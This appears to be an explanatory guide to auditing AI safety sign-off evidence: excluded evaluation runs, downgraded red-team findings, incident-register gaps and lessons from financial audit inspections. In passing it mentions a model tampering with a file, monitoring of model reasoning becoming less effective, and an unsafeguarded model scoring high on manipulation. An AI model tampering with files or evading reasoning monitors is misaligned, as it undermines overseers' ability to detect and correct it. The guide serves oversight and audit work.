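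Crashed runs need a different check, because dropping all of them could remove the model's best work. The auditor can recalculate the score as though the model had succeeded at every unfinished task. If the result is still below the threshold, the crashes don't affect the conclusion.

STREAM's sample texts show how to disclose an exclusion properly, by giving both the number and the reason. In one, the evaluators removed five questions because expert reviewers disagreed about them. In another, they removed 7 per cent of the responses because the graders could not reach a consensus. For whole runs, however, the standard requires only the number "included for the statistics reported", so the invented summary could meet that requirement by reporting eight runs, without disclosing any that were excluded.

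When a result is close to a threshold, a single exclusion can decide which side it falls on, so the auditor has to judge each exclusion separately. If she accepts only the reason for leaving out the 32 per cent run, the mean is 17.8 per cent. If she accepts only the reason for the 26 per cent run, it is 18.4. She should also notice that the team left out the four highest scores. If the exclusions had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 495. That is a good reason to look harder, though it doesn't prove manipulation, because internet access could both raise a score and justify discarding it.

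### Choosing the best of several results

A team can get a misleading figure even if nothing went wrong in any of its runs, by running the evaluation several times and reporting the result it likes best. For a danger evaluation, that is the lowest result.

Statisticians can calculate the size of this effect. If results follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected lowest of n results is μ − cσ, where c = n∫zφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹dz. The function φ is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ(z) is the chance that a value drawn from it falls below z. For five results, c is about 1.16. If the true mean is 19 per cent and the standard deviation is 3 points, the expected lowest result is 19 − 1.16 × 3, or about 15.5 per cent.

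| Runs to choose from | Expected lowest score | Chance that the lowest is below 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 37% |
| 2 | 17.3% | 60% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 75% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 14.4% | 99% |

A standard deviation of 3 points is realistic for an evaluation this size. With 100 independent tasks and an average success rate of 19 per cent, luck alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 3.9 points. Luck can't explain the 15-point gap in the 12-run example, though. Even with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, separating the four highest runs from the other eight would usually create a gap of only about 6 points between the two averages. The four missing runs must have differed from the others, and the auditor has to find out how.

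The best evidence that this kind of selection matters comes from a benchmark, where developers want high scores. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the weeks before releasing Llama 4.

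To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points in each direction, so the difference was probably noise, but a developer that could discard the lower score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. The researchers also could not see the scores of Meta's private versions. Their study shows that developers had the opportunity to select scores and would have benefited from doing so, but not that any developer has reported the lowest of several results on a safety test.

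A team can remove the opportunity by deciding how many runs to do and how to combine the results before testing starts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that researchers register their protocols for testing attacks and defences in advance and keep results that show no effect. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases. The maximum may matter more for a dangerous ability, since one success could do serious harm. In the invented example, the highest score in any run was 32 per cent, and a signer should know that figure whatever she decides about the average.

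### Matching the tested model to the released one

The tested checkpoint and the release version may behave differently even if their fingerprints match. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, so one fingerprint would match both. But Fable 5.1 blocks some biology and cybersecurity tasks that Mythos 5.1 can perform for vetted customers. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its system prompt, the standing text a model receives before a user's message, improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so the same weights can produce a different safety result with a different prompt.

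The auditor has to compare the whole configuration that was tested with the one the company is about to release, including the system prompt, the safety filters, the tools the model can use and the limits on its computing time. Some differences are deliberate. A developer should test without the safeguards to find out what a model could do for an attacker who gets past them, and with the safeguards on to show that a product refuses dangerous requests. A problem arises when the file uses one kind of test to support the other kind of claim. STREAM asks developers that have tested only an earlier version to estimate how the released model's abilities differ.

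People outside the company can check very little of this. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could also use, and no company let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. For example, customers could request a dated version of GPT-5 called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI's report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" without specifying which dated version produced them. One researcher scored the companies and the other audited the evidence. They relied only on public information, so a company with excellent internal records could still score badly.

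Abraham and Bucknall gave Anthropic only partial credit because some of the danger scores for Claude Opus 4.7 were the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to support a claim that a model is below a threshold, but a reader cannot tell what the released version scored. It is technically possible to identify the tested version more precisely. The hosting company Replicate labels each version of a model with a fingerprint, so an evaluator can later confirm that no bit has changed.

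The match can also end after release, when a company changes a filter or a prompt. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse when those conditions change.

### Following caveats through the drafts

To check whether the testers' findings were filtered, the auditor compares the wording of successive drafts, which is slower than comparing numbers. She obtains the testers' first written report and all later drafts, preferably from the document system's version history rather than from the manager who edited them. She lists each caveat, severity rating and disagreement in the first version and looks for it in the last.

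Suppose the testers in the invented example wrote, "Fourteen per cent is probably too low, because the model ran out of time on a third of the tasks." A manager changed this to "some tasks reached the time limit", and the final summary gave only the score. The edits removed the testers' view that the score was probably too low, although neither added a false statement.

Editors have to cut material, so the auditor asks whether restoring a missing caveat might change the decision. She can also show the final wording to the person who ran the test and ask whether he would stand by it. Some objections never appear in a draft because people raise them only in meetings, so she should speak to the testers without their managers present. STREAM partly addresses this by calling for reports to describe notable disagreements about what the results mean.

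An evaluation summary can mislead by leaving out a caveat. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with Tier 2, its second tier of harmful manipulation, on a test of running online influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer seemed hard enough and used simulated targets instead of people. It would be wrong to summarize this result as "no evidence of Tier 2 ability", but "scored in the Tier 2 range" would leave out two good reasons for doubt.

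Comparing versions also catches honest mistakes. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publishing it. The company removed a quotation that had actually come from Claude Opus 4.6, and it revised its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. A release committee that met before those corrections might have relied on the older findings.

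### How much developers publish

Researchers have studied public reports because they rarely see sign-off files. They have mostly found that the reports leave out information a reader would need to judge the result of a safety evaluation. Reed and colleagues graded the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM and found seven criteria that no report met. None of the reports gave an example question from a test or full details of how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, and the developers wrote them before STREAM existed.

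In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers, which covered general performance as well as safety. Each report was scored from 0 to 2 on how fully it explained each of nine aspects of the work, and the average was 0.86. Reports did best on the limitations of the evaluation, averaging 1.30, but averaged only 0.35 on the access and resources that the testers had and 0.15 on how the company chose and paid them. These scores measure disclosure, so a well-run evaluation would still score badly if its report left out details.

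A company can announce a safety review without publishing any of the evidence behind it. According to *EvalCards* (2025), Google's blog post on Gemini Flash 2.0 described a review by the company's Responsibility and Safety Committee, but gave no concrete findings and did not name the benchmarks the committee used.

The largest study, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), mainly concerns benchmarks. It covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none. Auditors inside a company should be able to find the missing settings in the logs, but readers of the public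 report cannot repeat the test without them.

More recent safety reports contain more detail. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. All three now report results. OpenAI disclosed that this monitoring had become notably less effective for GPT-6 Astra, which is evidence that developers sometimes publish bad news. But Anthropic defines some measures differently, so readers can't easily compare the companies.

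Better logs would help internal auditors as well as outsiders. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes a way to grade whether the logs of an agent's safety test can support a particular decision. None of the logs in its demonstration reached the top grade. This is weak evidence about real sign-off files, because nobody had prepared the public logs as evidence for a release, and even a test case the researchers built with full records missed the top grade.

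None of these studies compared a safety report with an independent list of the runs behind it. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. We therefore don't know how often developers leave unfavourable runs out of their safety results.

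## Testing red-team findings and incident records

Red-team findings and incidents are harder to check than evaluation scores because people describe them in prose and rate their severity by judgement, and no complete list of either exists by default.

Public databases differ widely in how many AI incidents they count. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. The two define an incident slightly differently, and the OECD's monitor tends to include news stories that combine several events.

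Suppose a sign-off file contains two claims about a model that a company's staff used from January to June. The first is that an outside firm reported 18 red-team findings, none critical, and that engineers have resolved all the serious ones. The second is that staff logged 60 incidents over those six months.

### Starting from records outside the file

Checking all 18 recorded findings and all 60 recorded incidents against their supporting evidence would not reveal a finding that was left out. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, requires an auditor who is looking for omissions to select from a source that contains the omitted items. For instance, if she suspects that a company has left sales out of its accounts, she starts from shipping documents and looks for the matching sales in the accounts.

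For a safety file, she needs records that other people created for other purposes.

| Source | What the auditor might find there | Why she might still miss something |
|---|---|---|
| Security tickets | A case in which the model used a password it should not have had | The security team may have described the breach without mentioning the model |
| Engineers' chat channels | Odd behaviour that somebody mentioned to colleagues but never reported | The company may delete old messages |
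| User reports | Harmful answers that got past the filters | Users seldom see what an agent does in the background |
| Vendor deliverables | Red-team findings that never reached the file | The vendor may have passed on some findings by phone |
| Monitoring alerts | Events that no person noticed at the time | The monitor may not have covered the system in question |

The auditor picks an item from the source and decides, under the company's written definition, whether it should be in the incident register before looking it up there. If she looked it up first, knowing that staff had left it out might persuade her that it didn't belong there.

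In the example, she searches the engineers' chat channels and finds 40 events that meet the definition. The register contains 24 of them, so she has found 16 omissions.

Police inspectors in England and Wales have used this kind of test for years. They sample incidents reported to a force, choosing types they expect to involve a crime, and check whether the force recorded one. In 2014 they estimated that forces were recording 80.5 per cent of reported crimes. By the 2021 to 2022 inspections the figure was 92.4 per cent, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found*. The regulator calls regular outside auditing a key driver of the improvement, and the nine forces it spoke to agreed. But the inspectors visited every force, leaving no uninspected group for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the inspections.

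For 2025, Cheshire PCC (2025), the county's police and crime commissioner, quotes a recording rate of 94.8 per cent, with an estimated 285,000 crimes unrecorded. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures because the government changed its counting rules in 2023. The rate is also an average, and recording was worst for violent crime, as BBC News reported in *More than 280,000 crimes unrecorded last year, watchdog finds*. Because an average can hide such differences, an auditor of AI incidents should calculate the omission rate separately for the most serious kinds.

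The police inspectors cannot count crimes that nobody reported, and tracing from chat channels likewise will not find an incident that nobody mentioned. Tracing also does not replace vouching. HMICFRS warns in *How effectively do the police record crime?* that over-recording distorts the figures too.

### Asking the testers directly

If an outside red team did the testing, the auditor can ask the testers directly what they found instead of relying on the file. Auditors call a written answer obtained directly from an outside party a confirmation, such as a bank confirming a company's balance. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request and receives the reply herself, which makes it harder for anyone to intercept or alter either one. This avoids the problem, described earlier, of outside reports reaching the auditor through the company.

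The auditor first needs a list of red-team testers. If the safety team supplies it, the firm with the most serious findings could be missing. Payment records, contracts and the list of outside accounts with access to the model are better sources.

The wording of the request also affects how reliable the reply is. A busy tester could easily say yes to "Do you agree that you reported 18 findings, none of them critical?" The auditor can instead send a blank form and ask the firm to list every finding, with its date, the version tested and the original rating. The PCAOB considers blank forms potentially more reliable, but warns that fewer people may return them because they take more effort. Asking the firm to reply only if it disagrees gives much weaker evidence, since silence could mean that nobody read the letter.

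Some of the auditor's most useful questions are about things a written report would leave out, such as whether the testers raised any problem only in a call, and whether anyone at the developer asked them to drop a finding or change a rating. Financial auditors sometimes ask a company's customers about oral side agreements for a similar reason.

A testing firm that hopes for another contract may play down a disagreement with the developer, while a freelance tester paid for each serious finding may exaggerate. The auditor should consider these incentives when she decides whom to ask and how far to trust the answer. If a firm doesn't reply, she follows up, and then looks for other evidence, such as the original report on the portal where the firm delivered it. Members of the developer's own red team are not outsiders, so she cannot use confirmation for their findings and needs the original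 notes and a private conversation with the people who wrote them.

In the example, the outside firm lists 21 findings instead of 18. Auditors call such a difference an exception. It may have an innocent explanation, so the auditor goes through the findings one by one.

### Findings that staff downgraded, merged or closed

The auditor compares the firm's rating for each finding with the rating in the file.

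| Firm's rating | Findings reported | Same rating in the file | Lower rating in the file | Merged into another finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| High | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 11 | 7 | 3 |

The file contains no critical findings, as claimed, but the firm reported three. Staff lowered the rating of two and merged the third into a less serious finding.

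A lower rating can be correct, since the firm may use a different scale or its testers may not have known that a filter in the finished product blocks the attack. The auditor looks for a reason written down at the time of the change and checks whether it is true. If the reason is a filter, she has someone repeat the attack on the version the company plans to release, with the filter on.

All seven changes lowered the rating. The two critical findings could not have gone up, but the other five could have. If staff had been equally likely to raise or lower each of those five, the chance of lowering them all would be 1 in 32. This pattern doesn't prove that anyone was under pressure to release the model, because outside testers who can't see a company's other safeguards might regularly overrate what they find. To separate the two explanations, the auditor can give the original findings to another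 specialist who knows about the safeguards but hasn't seen either set of ratings.

Merging findings makes sense when several attacks exploit the same weakness. The merged entry should keep the highest of the original ratings and a description of every attack. Otherwise, engineers may block one attack and mark the whole entry as resolved while another still works. The auditor therefore needs the results of trying each original attack against the fix.

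Findings marked "resolved" may also include some that engineers closed without fixing anything. If they accepted the risk, the auditor checks who made that decision, whether that person had the authority, and whether the signer will hear about it. If they closed a finding as a duplicate, she opens the other ticket, because it may have been closed as a duplicate of the first.

A "could not reproduce" result needs particular care because many attacks work only some of the time. If an attack succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time. She may then wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away.

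### Gaps, thresholds and late incidents

Ticketing software usually numbers incidents in order, so the auditor can easily check for missing ones. In the example, the 60 incidents have numbers between 1 and 68, so eight numbers are missing. Staff may have opened those tickets by mistake, or moved them to a restricted list because they contained personal details. The auditor asks the software's administrator for the deletion log and finds out what happened to each one. She also asks for the last number the software issued, because deleting tickets 69 and 70 would not leave a gap. This test can't detect incidents for which nobody opened a ticket.

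A company also has to decide how serious an event must be before staff log it, and a narrow definition can exclude many events. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), checked American hospitals' own incident systems for harm events that an earlier study had identified. Half were missing (49 per cent of harms from October 2018, according to TechTarget), down from the 86 per cent that the inspector general reported in 2012. In many cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm or said they did not normally log such events.

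More events can drop out at the next threshold, which is reporting to outside authorities. HHS OIG found in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* that the hospitals in its sample had captured 94 harm events. Fifteen met the rules for outside reporting, but the hospitals reported only five. Fifteen is too few for a precise rate, but the finding suggests that an auditor should test each threshold separately, not only the one between the event and the register.

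At an AI company, the auditor can sample events that fell just below the incident threshold and ask whether a signer would want to know about them. She should also check whether the threshold has changed. If staff stopped logging near misses in April, a fall in incidents after March does not mean the model became safer. Recounting the whole period under one definition will show whether incidents really fell.

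Staff can also reclassify an incident, for example as a bug, expected behaviour or authorised testing. The new label may be right, but it removes the event from the incident count. The auditor therefore obtains the history of every ticket that was ever classified as an incident and looks most closely at changes made shortly before the sign-off. Pressure to meet a release date could give staff a reason to reclassify incidents. British police officers had a similar reason to record fewer crimes when their forces linked crime recording to performance targets. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that forces now separate the people who record crime from those who monitor performance. A developer could similarly keep incident classification away from anyone responsible for meeting a release date.

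The last of these tests covers the time between the evidence cutoff and the decision. In the example, the cutoff is 30 June and the committee meets on 20 July. The auditor asks for every incident that staff opened, reopened or rated higher in those 20 days. Some of these incidents will have happened before the cutoff. If somebody discovers on 10 July that the model tampered with a file in May, the committee needs to know, even though the cutoff has passed.

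The auditor can estimate how many new incidents to expect. Staff logged 60 in 181 days, which is six or seven every 20 days. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of having none in 20 days is about 1 in 750. If an update covering 20 days lists no new incidents, she should therefore check whether staff were still logging them and whether the monitoring software was running.

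### How many items to check

The auditor can read all 21 findings and all 60 incidents. She probably can't read 10,000 monitoring alerts that staff dismissed as harmless, so she takes a random sample. The sample size depends on the error rate she wants to rule out.

If a share p of the alerts contains an error, a randomly chosen alert is correct with probability 1 − p, and all n alerts in a random sample are correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be no more than 5 per cent, so that a sample without errors is unlikely to be luck. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). For an error rate of 5 per cent, n is 58.4, which she rounds up to 59. If she checks 59 alerts and finds no errors, she can rule out an error rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence.

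| Error rate to rule out | Items to check, if all are correct | Errors that could remain in a list of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Just under 1,000 |
| 5% | 59 | Just under 500 |
| 1% | 299 | Just under 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Just under 10 |

The PCAOB gives 5 per cent or less as an example of an error rate that an auditor might tolerate when she needs strong assurance from the sample alone. That rate is far too high for dismissed alerts, though it may be reasonable for signatures on payments. Even if the auditor checked 299 dismissed alerts and found that all had been dismissed correctly, almost 100 of the 10,000 could still be real incidents. When Anthropic's staff reviewed the contractor platforms, they chose 30 red-teaming conversations at random. Even if all 30 were clean, a sample of that size could rule out an error rate of 10 per cent but not one of 9 per cent.

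The same formula applies to an attack that engineers could not reproduce. They would need 59 failed attempts in a row to rule out a success rate of 5 per cent or more.

If the auditor finds an error, the figures in the table no longer apply. To rule out a 5 per cent error rate while allowing for one error, she would have had to plan a sample of 93 items. She also has to find out what caused the error, because a deliberate deletion is more worrying than a slip, even though each counts as one error. If the records for a selected item are missing, she can start by counting that item as an error. If that would change her conclusion, she needs other evidence about the item. Either way, she should ask why the records are missing.

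An auditor must select alerts at random to draw conclusions about the whole list. She should also read alerts that look suspicious, but under the PCAOB's rules she cannot project the results from those alerts to the rest of the list.

The result applies only to the list the sample came from, however large the sample. If the auditor checks 299 tickets in an incident register and finds them all correct, she has good evidence about the register's tickets. But the register could still be missing half of the company's incidents, as the hospitals' systems were.

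### Estimating what neither source contains

Tracing from the chat channels revealed 16 incidents missing from the register. Other incidents may appear in neither source, and the auditor can estimate their number from the overlap between the two. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

The register contains 60 incidents and the chat channels contain 40, of which 24 are in both. The chat channels therefore contain 24 of the register's 60 incidents, or 40 per cent. If they also contain 40 per cent of all incidents, then their 40 incidents are 40 per cent of the total, and the total must be 100. In general, N = n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two sources and m is the number of incidents they share. Here N = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. The auditor knows of 60 + 40 − 24 = 76, so an estimated 24 are missing from both. (It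 is a coincidence that 24 is also the number in both.)

With sources this small, chance makes the estimate imprecise. A standard formula gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 81 to 118 incidents in total, so about 5 to 42 could be missing from both sources. The auditor also has to match the records correctly. If she missed six of the matches because two people had described the same incident differently, m would fall to 18 and the estimate would rise to 133.

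The most serious problem is that the method assumes the sources are independent, so that an incident in one is neither more nor less likely to be in the other. This is seldom true. Engineers discuss dramatic failures in chat and also log them, while a subtle failure may appear in neither place. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the company had 50 more incidents in a tool that neither source covers, the auditor would still find 60 incidents in one source, 40 in the other and 24 in both, and would still calculate a total of 100 when the true number was 150.

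Sources can also overlap too little. If engineers stop discussing a problem in chat once someone opens a ticket, the estimate will be too high.

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used this method to estimate how many killings by police its records had missed. In *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, Banks, Couzens and Planty (2015) compared the bureau's list with a separate FBI list for 2003 to 2009 and 2011. The bureau's list had 3,620 deaths and the FBI's had 3,385, with 1,681 on both. The basic formula gives about 7,290 deaths. After dividing the deaths into groups and making some adjustments, the researchers estimated 7,427. By that estimate, 2,103 deaths, or 28 per cent, were on neither list.

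They acknowledged that the lists were not independent, partly because some state officials had used the same reporting channels for both. They also treated 7,427 as a lower bound, because it was based on the assumption that police agencies that reported nothing had no deaths. If those agencies resembled the others, the total would be 9,937.

Two statisticians at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group tried to measure the effect of the overlap. With three or more lists, researchers can estimate how strongly any two depend on each other. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, did this for lists of killings in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria. Most pairs of lists overlapped more than independent ones would. When Lum and Ball assumed that the American lists were similar, their estimate rose to about 10,000. The uncertainty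 was large, however. Using only the Colombian lists, which they considered the most similar, the middle half of their estimates ran from 7,931 to 13,965, as Ball and Lum reported in *How many police homicides in the US?*

An auditor can use this approach to estimate how many incidents are missing from both sources. The estimate is θ × a × b / m, where a and b are the numbers of incidents found only in the first source and only in the second, and m is the number found in both. The odds ratio θ measures how much higher the odds are that an incident is in one source if it is also in the other, and equals 1 if the sources are independent. In the example, 36 incidents are only in the register, 16 are only in the chat channels and 24 are in both, so the estimate is 24θ.

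| Odds ratio (θ) | Missing from both sources | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 24 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 112 |
| 2 | 48 | 124 |
| 3 | 72 | 148 |

She cannot tell from the two sources alone which row is right. For the American police lists, an odds ratio of about 2.4 would give a total of 10,000, so the lower rows are plausible.

Research on AI agents shows how much the choice of sources matters. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system and interrupted log delivery for 15 to 45 seconds in each run, so that some records never arrived. A separate ledger kept the true number of actions. Theodoro estimated this number by combining the logs with a different kind of evidence, the changes the agents had left at the end of the run. The 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs.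 Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, most of them from times when the laptop was asleep or low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate is about 90 per cent.

Without evidence of what the agents had changed, only 10 of the 277 intervals contained the true number. The same interruptions had affected both logs, so comparing them revealed little about what both had lost. Counting gaps in the numbering worked in only 34 runs. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made losses a fifth more common for actions that leave no visible change. The interval then contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time but was hardly any wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning.

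For incident records, auditors should pair sources that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as security tickets and customer complaints, rather than two dashboards that draw on the same monitor. Public incident databases may not help much because, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges, they rely on media coverage and miss unreported incidents. They are especially unlikely to contain failures that happened inside a company. Even with well-chosen sources, the method will probably work less well for incidents than for log entries. The log entries in Theodoro's test were lost by accident, but people decide whether to report an incident, and they may leave the same embarrassing ones out of every source.

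Finding another source is often more useful than refining the estimate. The Bureau of Justice Statistics began searching the web for possible deaths and asking state officials to verify them. Its list grew from 496 killings in 2009 to 689 in 2011, when it contained an estimated 69 per cent of the total.

### What to tell the signer

An auditor can rarely establish that an incident record is complete. She should tell the signer which sources she searched, what she found there, what she could not examine and when she stopped looking. For the invented file, she might write:

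> The register contains 60 incidents, and we found 16 more in chat channels. We estimate that at least another 24 are in neither source. The true number is probably higher, because both sources depend on staff noticing a problem and mentioning it. We could not read the security team's restricted tickets. We searched for new incidents up to 18 July.

This is much more useful than "the incident record appears substantially complete". "At least" is a judgement about the likely direction of the error, so she should be ready to explain it. The signer should also see the range of 5 to 42 that chance alone allows.

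Crime statistics provide a precedent for warning readers about incomplete records. In 2014, the UK's statistics regulator removed the "National Statistics" designation from the recorded crime figures for England and Wales because of concerns about how police recorded crime, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR launches review of the quality of police recorded crime statistics*. Statisticians continued to publish the figures without the designation.

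The signer then has to decide whether the release would still be acceptable if some of the missing incidents were serious. If 2 of the 76 known incidents were serious, and the 24 missing ones are serious at the same rate, the chance that at least one missing incident is serious is 1 − (74/76)²⁴, or about 47 per cent. The real chance could be lower if people nearly always report serious incidents, or higher if they conceal them. A signer who would not approve the release with one more serious incident on the record should ask for the restricted tickets first, or limit the release until somebody has read them.

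## What audit inspections and experiments show about checking supplied information

The tests described so far help a signer only if auditors carry them out properly and the tests find real errors. The longest record of whether auditors do this work comes from financial audit, where inspectors have been checking them for more than twenty years. Experiments measure how well people and software notice missing or false information.

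### How often auditors skip the work

PCAOB inspectors pick some of a firm's completed audits, read the working papers for selected parts and interview the people who did the work. If they still suspect a fault after discussing it with the firm, they send a comment form, a written notice the firm can answer. Part I.A of the inspection report covers the most serious faults, where inspectors conclude that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

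In an integrated audit, the auditor gives one opinion on a company's accounts and another on its financial controls. Inspectors examined 309 integrated audits by eight large American firms in 2010. In 46 of them, or 15 per cent, the auditor did not have enough evidence for the opinion on controls, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013). Another 16 per cent had less serious faults in the same work. Poor testing of controls can also weaken the audit of the accounts, because auditors who trust a company's controls check its accounts less. In 39 of the 46 audits, the auditor also lacked enough evidence for the opinion on the accounts.

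The alert lists failure to test data and reports from company systems among the faults that inspectors often cited in those years, but gives no number for it.

The PCAOB staff report *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) found that in both 2021 and 2022, about 17 per cent of comment forms cited auditors who had not done enough to test whether data and reports were accurate and complete. The PCAOB's news release (2024) instead gave 17 per cent as the share of inspected audits with this fault. If inspectors sent 50 comment forms about 100 audits, 17 per cent of the forms could involve at most nine audits, but if they sent 200 forms, it could involve as many as 34. The staff report is the better source, and its figure is a share of the faults that inspectors raised.

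Many of these faults involve specialised information that an auditor might prefer to leave to experts, such as the size of an oil company's reserves or a pension scheme's membership list. Canadian Accountant describes an inspection that found PwC Canada had not tested any controls over the accuracy and completeness of one client's estimates of reserves and resources.

One example in the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) closely resembles a release sign-off. An audit team tested a manager's review but did not consider that the manager had incomplete information, so it could not tell whether the review could catch a serious error. Another team never tested the reports used in a control because the company's own system had produced them. Other teams chose accounting entries to examine without properly checking that the list of entries was complete.

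All these auditors had a written rule, professional training and a regulator who might read their files. Safety reviewers at AI companies usually have no such rule or regulator, so they are probably no more reliable at checking the information they are given.

### What an inspection rate measures

The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding halved between 2023 and 2025. The PCAOB put it at 46 per cent for 2023 and first estimated 39 per cent for 2024. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives 38 per cent for 2024 and 23 per cent for 2025, when inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms.

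| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| All six US firms in global networks | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

These rates cover every kind of serious fault, so they don't show whether auditors have become better at testing supplied information in particular.

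The published rates also don't represent all audits, because inspectors deliberately select riskier ones. At the firms they visit every year, they choose about three-quarters of the audits they inspect for their risk and about a fifth at random. In 2024, the PCAOB expected 37 per cent of the risk-based selections to end up in Part I.A, but only 19 per cent of the random ones, which suggests that the published rates overstate how common serious faults are. In 2023, the two figures were almost the same, at 40 and 39 per cent. Either the inspectors were no better than chance at spotting weak audits that year, or the random group was too small to give a stable figure. Inspectors also read only parts of each audit and do not try to find every fault, which lowers the published rates.

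A Part I.A finding means the auditor lacked evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* makes this point on behalf of the audit industry. The PCAOB agrees, but notes that audit firms often do more work after such a finding. This work sometimes confirms the original opinion and sometimes uncovers a serious error that leads the company to restate its accounts.

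Inspectors also rely on supplied information, because the audit firm prepares the working papers they read. The PCAOB is cutting the time firms have to assemble their final file after releasing an audit report from 45 days to 14, partly to leave less time for anyone to alter the papers improperly. An AI company could similarly lock the sign-off file on the day of the decision, so that a later auditor would see what the committee saw.

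### Better audits or gentler inspectors

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 20 to 8 per cent in one year. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. Ernst & Young's rate was 37 per cent in 2023, 28 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025.

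The essay suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The report dates are also odd, because all four firms' reports had the same date in 2025 but the 2026 dates were spread over nine weeks. The essay suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings that inspectors had proposed. It acknowledges that this is speculation, and the law keeps most of the evidence secret.

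The other American firms with more than 100 listed clients improved even more than the top four, with deficiency rates falling from 52 to 18 per cent, which is difficult to explain as a favour to the four most influential firms. The fall could reflect a general loosening of standards or a real improvement across the industry. Inspectors were still finding faults, however. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports rates of 34 and 33 per cent for BDO and Grant Thornton, the other two American members of global networks.

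There was no similar improvement worldwide. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions. Findings have generally decreased since the survey began in 2014, but the number of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022. In the United States, inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

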